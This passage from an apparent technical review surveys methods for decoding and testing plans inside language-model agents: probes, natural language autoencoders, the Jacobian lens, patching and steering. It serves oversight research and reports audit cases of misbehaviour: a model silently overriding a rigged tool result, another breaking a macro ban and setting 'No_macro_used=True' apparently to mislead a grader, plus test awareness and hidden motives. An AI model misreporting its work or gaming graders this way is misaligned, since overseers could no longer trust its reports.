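Hanna and Ameisen tested the animal case by giving models the first sentence of a children's story and asking for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. On Llama-3 8B, their probe came close to the original result, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). On several Qwen-3 models, the probe scored below 0.5.

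They then replaced the activations at the last token of one prompt, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the probe had found a plan, the second animal should have appeared. It appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested, and the original animal usually stayed. The model still had access to the rest of the first prompt, so this doesn't rule out a plan stored at other tokens. But the sentences themselves gave little sign of one. One describes "a small, curious fox" darting into a garage, and "small, curious" would fit many other animals.

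### A language model finds its way through a grid

Arghal and colleagues applied probes to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, acting as an agent in a grid. The model received the grid as text, with one token per cell, and moved up, down, left or right towards a goal square. After each move, it received the new grid and reasoned again. The grids ranged in size from 7×7 to 15×15 and in layout from open floors to mazes.

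The agent could always see the whole grid. Language models did badly when parts of it were hidden, and even GPT-5.1-Thinking backtracked needlessly and headed for known dead ends. The researchers therefore excluded partly hidden grids, so the experiments don't test the exploration and memory that most practical agents need.

They first compared the agent's moves with the shortest routes. On 7×7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on 15×15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, but irrelevant objects did have an effect. When a grid contained a key but no door to open, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, but 75% of those went towards the key.

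The researchers recorded activations at layers 7, 15 and 23, at three tokens just before the model started reasoning and three just after it finished. The probe took these activations and one cell's coordinates, and predicted whether that cell held the agent, the goal, a wall, open floor or padding outside the grid. Running the probe on every cell produced a complete map, which the researchers call a cognitive map.

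Using layer 15 activations from before the model began reasoning, a non-linear probe with 1,024 hidden units labelled about 70% of cells correctly, and 75.7% on 11×11 grids. A linear probe labelled 39.1% correctly. The non-linear probe found the goal and the agent in most grids, but it also marked neighbouring cells and often missed walls. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model has a coarse map and encodes it non-linearly.

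The evidence for "non-linearly" is weak, because a linear probe of this design had almost no chance of succeeding. Its score for "goal" is the sum of a term from the activations and a term from the cell's coordinates. The activations therefore shift the score by the same amount in every cell, so the probe has almost no way to place the goal in a different cell for each grid. A separate linear probe for each cell would be a fairer test.

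The map decoded by the probe was 75% accurate before the model reasoned and 60% accurate afterward. The researchers suggest that the model had moved from representing its surroundings to choosing an action. The model may still be able to use the map, because it can attend to the earlier tokens where the probe found it.

**A mistaken map or a neglected goal.** An agent that walks away from the goal may not be pursuing it, or it may be wrong about where the goal is. To separate these cases, the researchers computed the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with what the agent did:

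recovery = non-optimal moves that would be optimal on the decoded map / all non-optimal moves

If the goal is to the right but the decoded map puts it to the left, a move to the left counts as recovered, because the agent was apparently pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map. Recovery averaged 57.9% over the five grid sizes. It was 88.4% in sparse grids and 37.4% in mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the agent's errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

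The measure assumes that errors in the decoded map are the agent's and not the probe's. The researchers also report that on 7×7 grids, 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid. Combined with the other averages, this means that about 9% of all moves on these grids were right only on the real grid, while about 1% were right only on the decoded map. So on small grids, the agent had information that the probe missed. On 15×15 grids, both shares were about 13%. It would be useful to compare the recovery rate with the rate on maps with random errors of the same size, since some wrong moves will look right on almost any wrong map.

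**Decoding the plan.** The researchers trained a second probe, a small transformer, on 3,000 runs to predict the agent's next ten moves from the activations at a single moment. This plan decoder had one output slot for each move and filled all ten at once.

A decoder that predicts moves one at a time would see its own earlier predictions. After "right, right", it could guess "right" again because routes often continue in a straight line, and the result would look like a coherent plan even if the activations specified only the first move. Predicting every move at once prevents the decoder from using earlier predictions this way, but it has four layers and could still work out part of a route from whatever map the activations contain.

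The score is prefix accuracy, the share of runs in which the first N predicted moves all match the agent's actual moves. With four possible moves, random guessing gives 0.25^N, or about 0.39% for N = 4.

| Moves predicted correctly in a row | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.31% | 53.92% | 25% |
| 4 | 13% | 9% | 0.39% |
| 5 | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |

Reasoning made the next move easier to decode and the longer sequence harder. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a longer plan to the immediate action. With 300 test runs, the difference at four moves is about 39 runs against 27, which is suggestive at best.

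Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because moves along a route are not independent. Suppose, for example, that an agent continues in the same direction two times out of three. Always predicting four moves in one direction would succeed in about 0.25 × (2/3)³ = 7.4% of runs, without any access to the activations. The decoder's 13% is less than twice that rate, though it is about 33 times the 0.39% expected from random guessing. The agent also reasoned afresh on an updated grid before each later move, so the decoder may have predicted what the agent would decide later rather than read a plan the agent already had.

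Arghal and colleagues say that causal links between these representations and behaviour remain to be established. Their first attempt gave mostly negative results. They swapped in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, so that the best move was different. Swapping a single layer never changed the model's action in 456 attempts, even at the layers and tokens where the probes had worked, though swapping all layers at once always did.

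### Tool calls and subgoals

Deployed agents mostly call tools, and the probes for them are simpler. According to the review of earlier work in *Structured but Silent* (2026), these probes mainly predict whether a model will call a tool or whether a call will fail. Probes that predict failure can serve as alarms during a run.

A probe's usefulness depends on the label it is trained to predict. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) had models answer questions without tools and marked a tool as necessary when the model got the answer wrong. Linear probes on the activations at the end of the prompt predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 in six models. The models often failed to act on this information, so an operator could not use such a probe to tell whether an agent was about to skip a lookup.

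An operator would need labels based on what the agent does, as in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026). Linear probes in that paper predicted whether the model would call a tool, with a Matthews correlation (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) of at least 0.4 across many layers and tokens in nearly every model. The signal was strongest in late layers and near the end of the input, where one would expect a decision the model is about to carry out. The tests used arithmetic problems and questions about common misconceptions, not long tasks.

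Predicting an agent's next tool may not require a probe. *SPORK* (2026) interrupted Qwen3-32B after its first token and forced it to begin a tool call. In 98.3% of cases on GAIA, a set of research tasks for agents, the model named the same tool that it chose when left to reason normally. The figure was 74.6% on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The exact arguments took longer to settle. On GAIA, they matched in 7.6% of cases at the start, 61.0% after four-fifths of the reasoning and 97.5% at the end. Any probe for the next tool should have to beat this method, although forcing a call cannot reveal when an agent intends to make none.

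Evidence that probes can read subgoals in realistic agents is weaker. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trained linear probes on agents' activations at successive steps in two text-based worlds, one for science experiments and one for household chores. In the science world, successful and failed runs began to diverge at the third step. That could help predict failure, but it doesn't identify the subgoal the agent was pursuing.

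*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports clearer results from a six-layer transformer trained on movements in a small grid world. Linear probes recovered the current subgoal from the model's deeper layers, even though the training data never named the subgoals. However, the transformer is not a language model, and its designers knew all the subgoals in advance. To train such probes on a coding agent, someone would have to decide what counts as a subgoal and then label thousands of steps.

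The same requirement limits what a probe can uncover. A probe for V could work perfectly without revealing that the refund agent paid because of a threat. Finding that out would take a separate probe for the threat.

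## Translating activations into words

Several newer methods describe an activation in words, so a researcher can examine what it contains without first choosing labels, as probes require. However, readers may mistake a fluent description of an agent's intentions for a finding even when it is false.

### Natural language autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of models, one that compresses its input and one that rebuilds the input from the compressed form. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use a short English text as the compressed form. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Their method describes one activation at a time:

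1. The researchers run the target model on some text and save the activation h at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. A copy of the target model, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with h inserted in place of one token's usual vector. It writes a description z of four or five short snippets.
3. A second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that produced h. It reads z, without seeing h or the original text, and outputs its estimate ĥ.
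4. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning that rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover h.

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of ĥ) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0.

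This objective doesn't require z to be readable, and in some early runs the score rose while the text turned into gibberish. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting from that style. The descriptions therefore start out as one model's guesses about another, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after this first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 after full training on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

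The researchers tested the descriptions in five settings where they knew some of the information that the activation should contain. Scores improved with training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that read only the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they don't show that the descriptions reveal anything hidden. The researchers also checked whether the descriptions carried a secret code between the two copies. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French lowered FVE only a little, which suggests that the reconstructor relies on their ordinary meaning.

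In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) set a harder test using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which they asked to judge a blogger's age group, a book's period and the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. Its activations evidently contained information it could not report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the documents alone, so the descriptions may add less when a stronger model is available to read the text.

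### Intentions and plans in the Claude audits

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that it sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, the model had to use a code tool to compute a sum. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where Opus misreported the result, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

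They checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. The graph showed that the model used both numbers but relied more on its own. An expected decision flow for a tool-using agent should rule out this kind of influence. For example, a refund agent could look up every order and still base its decision on an impression it had already formed.

The researchers also edited descriptions to test whether the model's behaviour would change to match. Opus usually rhymed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "rabbit", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, adjusted related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation at the line break. "Rabbit" disappeared,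 and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

In another experiment, the system prompt implied that even numbers earned a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and steered the model with the difference, odd answers became more common than when they steered with a random vector. The edit did not name the desired answer, so it could not have worked just by promoting a word, as the "mouse" edit might have. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

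### Why a false description can reconstruct well

The descriptions often contain invented details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a description that attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

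All these checks concern claims about the input text, which anyone can compare with the text itself. Claims about intentions are harder to check. During an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model wrote a script that used macros, which its instructions had forbidden, and defined the variable "No_macro_used=True" at the top. The descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. That reading is plausible, but the reconstruction score doesn't confirm it.

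Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain why in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A description can give the reconstructor the information it needs to pick out the right activation without being correct about what the activation does. Suppose a description of the refund agent reads "the customer has threatened a bad review, and the agent will pay to avoid it". If the activation represents the threat and the upcoming payment, mentioning both will help the reconstructor rebuild it. But the words "to avoid it" could be the verbaliser's inference, and the score might be just as good without them.

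Some evidence suggests that a text can identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar method whose texts were enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations. Bazzani and Mossing found that, as training continued, reconstruction kept improving while the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about the technique the model was using to solve a mathematics problem. A short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions more accurate, but using these rewards and penalties throughout training made them vague. This training, too, covers only claims that someone can verify.

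### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, produces a ranked list of words and does not need a second model to write a description. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to find what an activation disposes the model to say, now or later. A small change to an activation at layer ℓ spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vectors at that token and every later one. A matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, approximates these effects. The researchers average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

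J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one prompt. To read an activation h, they compute:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

W_U is the matrix the model uses to convert its final vector into a score for each token, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" ranks high in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

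The lens assigns every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. The J-space is the set of activations that are weighted sums of a small number of these directions, typically up to 25, with no negative weights. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activations.

To test whether the model uses a concept, the researchers swap it for another. They place the directions for "spider" and "ant" side by side in a matrix V, measure how much of each the activation contains, and exchange the two amounts:

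c = V⁺h
h_new = h + V(swap(c) − c)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, separates the two amounts even when the directions overlap. If the activation contains 6 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the swap changes these to 1 unit of "spider" and 6 of "ant" and leaves the rest of the activation the same.

**Intermediate concepts.** After this swap, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, swaps produced the matching new answer 54% of the time on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model used the concept to compute the answer, and that the swap did not work merely because the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer "8".

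Sonnet 4.5 followed "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight". The lens already showed the rhyme word, "fight", at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, from "coming" to "morning", so this example meets Hanna and Ameisen's requirement that a planned word also influence the wording that leads up to it.

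In the experiment closest to an agent's branch condition, the model received a prompt containing a history of choices between A and B, a statement that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and an instruction to consider repeating or switching its choice. The prompt named both strategies, but the lens mainly showed the one that fitted the outcome. Swapping the strategies reversed the model's choice in both directions.

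Swaps are less reliable when the same concept is used to answer different kinds of question. For example, the researchers replaced France with China in questions about capitals, languages and continents. Across 16 types of question, covering countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when their strength was doubled. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

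Some computation also bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and a question about it, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" only at the tokens of the question. With this swap, the model said French when asked to name the language, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. An agent could also make a well-practised decision without using the J-space, so a threat could influence the decision even if "threat" did not appear in the lens.

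The lens is also limited to concepts that fit into one token, so it has trouble finding a concept like "over the refund limit". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) scores longer phrases and checks whether their ranking changes when a different activation replaces the original.

### Decoding the next paragraph

A plan may be longer than a word or a phrase. In *PARASCOPES*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a whole upcoming paragraph from Llama 3.2 3B's activations at the paragraph break before it. Their first decoder, Continuation, copies these activations into a nearly blank prompt and has the same model continue writing. The second, TAE (text autoencoder), uses a linear map to convert the activations into a vector that a separate model, SONAR, can turn into text.

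The researchers measured how similar the decoded text was to the actual paragraph. They compared the decoders against a blank prompt, a prompt that revealed the paragraph's first five tokens, and the model writing the paragraph again from the full context.

| Source of the text | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Continuation decoder | 0.43 |
| First five tokens revealed | 0.50 |
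| TAE decoder | 0.55 |
| Rewritten from the full context | 0.82 |

The TAE decoder was better at recovering the subject. A language-model judge placed 76% of its paragraphs in at least a related field, compared with 43% for Continuation. Continuation recovered more detail: 15% of its paragraphs had details that matched at least moderately, compared with 3% for TAE. The researchers also tried to decode an outline of the whole document from the end of the prompt, and recovered the general subject fairly often but few details.

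A blank prompt is a weak baseline because it contains no information about the document. The activations at a paragraph break may represent only the topic so far, and the next paragraph usually stays on that topic. A fairer comparison would have a model predict the next paragraph from the user's request or the previous paragraph.

A further experiment partly avoids this problem by making the topic change. Gemma 2 9B wrote one paragraph on each of two unrelated topics, and the researchers decoded its activations near the break between them. Similarity to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The model seems to have represented the next topic only when it was about to write about it. If the same holds for agents, a description taken early in a step could miss a subgoal that forms just before the agent acts. Pochinkov and colleagues leave open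 how far the decoded information causes the later text.

### How to check a description

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) breaks descriptions into separate claims, which helps because one sentence can mix a correct topic with an invented motive. A researcher can then check whether a second method supports each claim, whether the claim predicts behaviour, and whether changing the state it describes changes behaviour.

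A second method gives the most convincing support when it does not rely on a model to write the explanation, as with the attribution graph for the rigged tool. Even then, both methods may produce the same word without establishing what it means. Gurnee and colleagues studied a case where Opus 4.6 silently corrected a tool's wrong output. The lens showed "hiding" as the model called the tool, before the wrong result came back. The researchers attributed the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private, although it could be read as a sign of an intention to deceive.

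Researchers can check descriptions of activations directly against the truth when a model has been trained to keep a known secret. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a particular word. They described how each trained model's activations differed from the original model's and recovered the word for most of the models, though a secret word is much simpler than an agent's reason for acting.

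Predicting behaviour is a stricter test. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answers marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed. A second model judged from a description of Qwen's activation whether the mark had influenced Qwen's answer. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the changes to the method clearly helped.

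Bazzani and Mossing also cite an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which several activation-based methods, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether editing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is discouraging for using these methods to check a decision flow, because a causal model consists largely of such predictions.

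Interventions show that a state has an effect, but they may not establish what it represents. Anthropic reports that descriptions of Opus 4.6 suggested it knew it was being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. The measure generally fell when researchers made test prompts more realistic. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing artificial-looking prompts, rather than a belief about being tested, would respond the same way. They make a similar point about the reward experiment, where the edited state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

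### Finding a variable the designer left out

Despite these weaknesses, a description can suggest a hypothesis that nobody had thought to test. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one case, the descriptions portrayed the user as a native Russian speaker even before the message mentioned vodka. Few people would have trained a probe for that, but the finding led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English and left the answers in the original language.

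Searches like this often fail. In a test on a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive, an automated auditor with access to the descriptions but not the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs. Without the descriptions, it succeeded in less than 3%.

Suppose the refund agent escalates some 80-euro claims that it should pay according to the decision table. V is true and L is false in every case, so the flow doesn't explain the escalations. The operator generates descriptions at several tokens just before the decision, for these claims and for similar ones that the agent paid. The descriptions of the escalated claims repeatedly mention a customer who often asks for refunds, while the others rarely do. The designer had not considered that the lookup returns the customer's refund history along with the order.

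The operator can now define a variable R, which is true if the customer has had more than three refunds in the past year. The shop's records give the value of R for every run, so the operator can check whether escalations correlate with R without relying on the descriptions. The operator then repeats the same requests with a different refund history. If the decision changes while V and L stay the same, the history influences D.

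The operator then has to decide whether refund history should influence the decision. If frequent refunds are a good reason to involve staff, R belongs in the decision table. If not, the existing causal model already excludes this influence, because R does not appear in the equation for D. Neither result would show which activations carry the refund history to the decision.

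## Testing whether a decoded plan causes behaviour

Probes and descriptions can suggest that the refund agent's activations contain V. To test whether the agent uses V, researchers change the activations and check whether its decision changes.

### Present but unused

After the lookup, some attention heads will carry "order found" to later tokens along with much else, and a probe could read V there. Barez and colleagues note that later layers may never use the property that a probe decodes.

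A component in a later layer reads the residual stream h by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, W. For some directions v, Wv = 0, and therefore

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

If every later component computes the same result with or without v, then v has no effect on the output. A probe can still detect v because it has its own weights.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features a probe uses to decode truthfulness from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with the features the model itself uses. The features most closely aligned with the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those the model appeared to rely on. Removing features that the probe and the model shared flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% when equally many probe-only features were removed and 1% when random features were removed. Removing the probe-only features mainly changed the probe's reading.

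### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces activations in one run with activations from another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that would work like this for the refund agent:

1. Write two inputs that differ in one respect. In the clean input, the lookup shows that the order belongs to the customer. In the altered input, it belongs to someone else. The rest of the text is identical, and both inputs have the same number of tokens.
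2. Run the model on the altered input and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the clean input, but overwrite the residual stream at one layer and one token with the saved vector. All later layers then compute from the replacement.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards that of the altered run.
5. Repeat for every layer and token of interest.

For step 4, Heimersheim and Nanda put most trust in the logit difference, LD. Here, LD is the logit (the model's raw score) for "pay" minus the logit for "refuse", and the size of the effect is

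effect = (LD_patched − LD_clean) / (LD_altered − LD_clean)

If the logit difference (LD) is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the altered run and −2 after the swap, the effect is 6/8, or 75%. Probabilities are less reliable, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The LD can also mislead, because a swap that only damages the model will lower the logit for "pay" and so look like a move towards "refuse". The researcher should therefore check both logits separately.

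Researchers can copy activations between the clean and altered runs in either direction. Copying altered activations into the clean run ("noising") tests whether the original activations were necessary for the behaviour, while copying clean activations into the altered run ("denoising") tests whether they are sufficient to restore it.

Restoring a variable in the altered run and corrupting it in the clean run can give different results. Suppose the altered request is both unverified and over the limit. Restoring V alone will not bring back the payment, but corrupting either variable in the clean run will stop it. Suppose instead that the agent stores V at two tokens and needs only one of them. Corrupting one copy then has no effect, but restoring one copy brings back the payment.

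A successful swap also doesn't show where the network computed V. Activations at layer 30 contain the results of the first 29 layers, so restoring them may work even if layer 30 only passes V along.

### Path patching, ablation and steering

A component can affect the output directly and through other components. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) calls the sum of these influences the total effect, which ordinary patching measures. Path patching isolates one route. To test the route from component A through component B, a researcher replaces A's output in a first run and records B's resulting output. In a second run, the researcher leaves A alone and inserts B's recorded output. If the behaviour changes, A can influence it through B.

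Ablation removes information instead of exchanging it. The researcher replaces a component's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. A narrower version removes only the direction w that a probe has found:

h_new = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), Elazar and colleagues removed the decoded directions and measured how much the model's performance changed.

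Steering adds a vector to the activations. A common choice is the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input, multiplied by a strength α:

h_new = h + α(mean_target − mean_source)

These procedures support different claims:

| Procedure | What a change in behaviour supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The swapped activations carry a difference between the inputs that affects the output | Which part of the difference matters |
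| Path patching | The influence can travel along this route | Whether other routes exist |
| Ablation | The behaviour depends on what the researcher removed | What information it supplied |
| Steering | Adding this vector is enough to shift the behaviour | Whether the model uses this direction when nobody adds it |

### Where models keep a planned rhyme

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui used probes and patching on the same task, completing the second line of a rhyming couplet. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

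Decoding a plan is easy to confuse with showing that the plan causes behaviour. A layer and token hold a planning-compatible representation if a probe can decode the coming rhyme word there substantially better than at other tokens. The layer and token form a causally active planning site if replacing their activations with those from a run with a different rhyme substantially redirects the output to that rhyme.

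In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break, which the model reads just before it writes the second line, predicted the rhyme word clearly better than probes at the first token of that line. The advantage grew with model size, and in Gemma-3 it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. The rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess from word frequencies, so the result does not reflect a general ability to decode distant words.

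Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts in the patching experiments and drew 20 samples per pair, or 100 for each layer and token. In one pair, the first line ended in "fright" in one prompt and "fear" in the other, and the second line began "and hoped that" in both. After a swap at the last word of the first line, a model that had read "fright" continued with "someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

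At the line break, only Gemma-3-27B responded. The rhyme changed in 63% of samples at layer 33, the best layer, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the rate stayed near zero in every layer, even though the probes had decoded the rhyme there. Swapping all layers at once gave the same contrast:

| Model | Rhyme changed by a swap at the last word | Rhyme changed by a swap at the line break |
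|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Ma and Rui describe a handoff in Gemma-3-27B. In the early layers, swaps at the last word of the first line change the rhyme. Around layer 30 of 62, those swaps lose most of their effect, and swaps at the line break begin to change the rhyme instead. The other large models also rhyme, but they use the last word throughout. The information at their line breaks may just be a copy that attention made.

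The rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across only five pairs, so the contrast between models is more certain than the exact rate. The contrast also appeared when Ma and Rui used steering instead of swaps, with ten rhyme schemes and 100 prompts for each. Steering at Gemma's line break produced the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of samples across layers 30 to 40. Swaps had a lower rate, perhaps partly because the steering vector was multiplied by 1.5.

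Ma and Rui swapped the outputs of individual attention heads at the line break to find out how information about the rhyme gets there. No single head had a measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly each attended from the line break to the last word, and swapped the highest-ranked ones together. Swapping up to three heads had almost no effect, but swapping five changed the rhyme in 46% of samples.

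They used path patching to isolate the route. First, they swapped only the last word's activations and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. Then they inserted those outputs into an otherwise clean run. The rhyme changed in 57% of samples, compared with 63% when they replaced the entire residual stream at the best layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did swapping MLP outputs.

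The 90% figure is rough. Ma and Rui chose five heads because that number scored highest on the same five pairs, and the interval for the ratio extends past 100%. Adding more heads weakened the effect, to 47% with ten and 32% with fifteen. Still, a few heads in layers 28 and 30 seem to carry most of the rhyme information to the line break.

### Steering rhymes in 23 models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) looked for planned rhymes by steering 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing", they averaged the activations at the end of 85 first lines from each family and took the difference between the two averages. They added 1.5 times this difference to the model's activations at a single token, then let the model write the second line.

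Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, though less well in a few that rhymed poorly anyway. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2-9B. The Gemma-3-27B result agrees with Ma and Rui's. The effect in Gemma-2-9B, which they did not test, shows that a model does not have to be especially large to use the line break.

Maar and colleagues tested whether the rest of the second line leads up to the rhyme, since a changed rhyme alone doesn't establish planning. A model could choose the rhyme only at the final word, based on the first line. They took a line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted "trick" and the whole first line, and had the model fill in the last word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as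 normal lines led to the old one. The planned rhyme therefore influences the words before it, as Hanna and Ameisen require, even in models that don't use the line break.

The same pattern appeared in short answers. Steering the model from "an eye" towards "a heart" at the end of a question changed how often it wrote "an" or "a", before it had named either organ.

To examine how Gemma-2-9B uses the steered information, they also took the outputs of two attention heads from steered runs on four couplets and inserted them into unsteered runs. This reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next token. The two heads read from the end of the first line while the model writes the second, whereas the five heads in Gemma-3-27B carry information about the rhyme to the line break.

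Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma-3-27B uses the line break in ordinary runs or responds to it only when someone inserts a different rhyme. Maar and colleagues provide some evidence by blocking attention to parts of the first line. The model still planned its rhymes well when they blocked either the line break or the line's last word, though not as well as with neither blocked. It failed when they blocked both. So the line break seems to contribute in ordinary runs, but the model can also plan without it by using the last word.

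### Activations outside their normal range

An intervention can put a network into a state that no real input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose normal activations fill a circle of radius r around the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin and so outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues found such departures from normal activations with several common methods, including steering with average differences.

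The departure is harmless if later layers ignore it. But it may also activate a pathway that the model never normally uses and still produce the expected answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction instead of the whole activation. One direction, v_disconnected, differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. Another, v_dormant, would affect the output but hardly varies between normal inputs. Consider their combination:

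v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

A swap along v uses the difference between the inputs along the first direction to change the value along the second. The output changes as predicted, although the model normally uses neither direction for the task.

One proposed check is to flag activations that lie unusually far from normal ones. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested checks of this kind by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on all normal test prompts, and the researchers could switch them off to see which successful interventions depended on them.

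Distance from normal activations did not reliably detect successes that depended on a hidden pathway. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.20 to 0.62 for distance to the nearest normal activation and from 0.28 to 0.82 for Mahalanobis distance, depending on the model and task.

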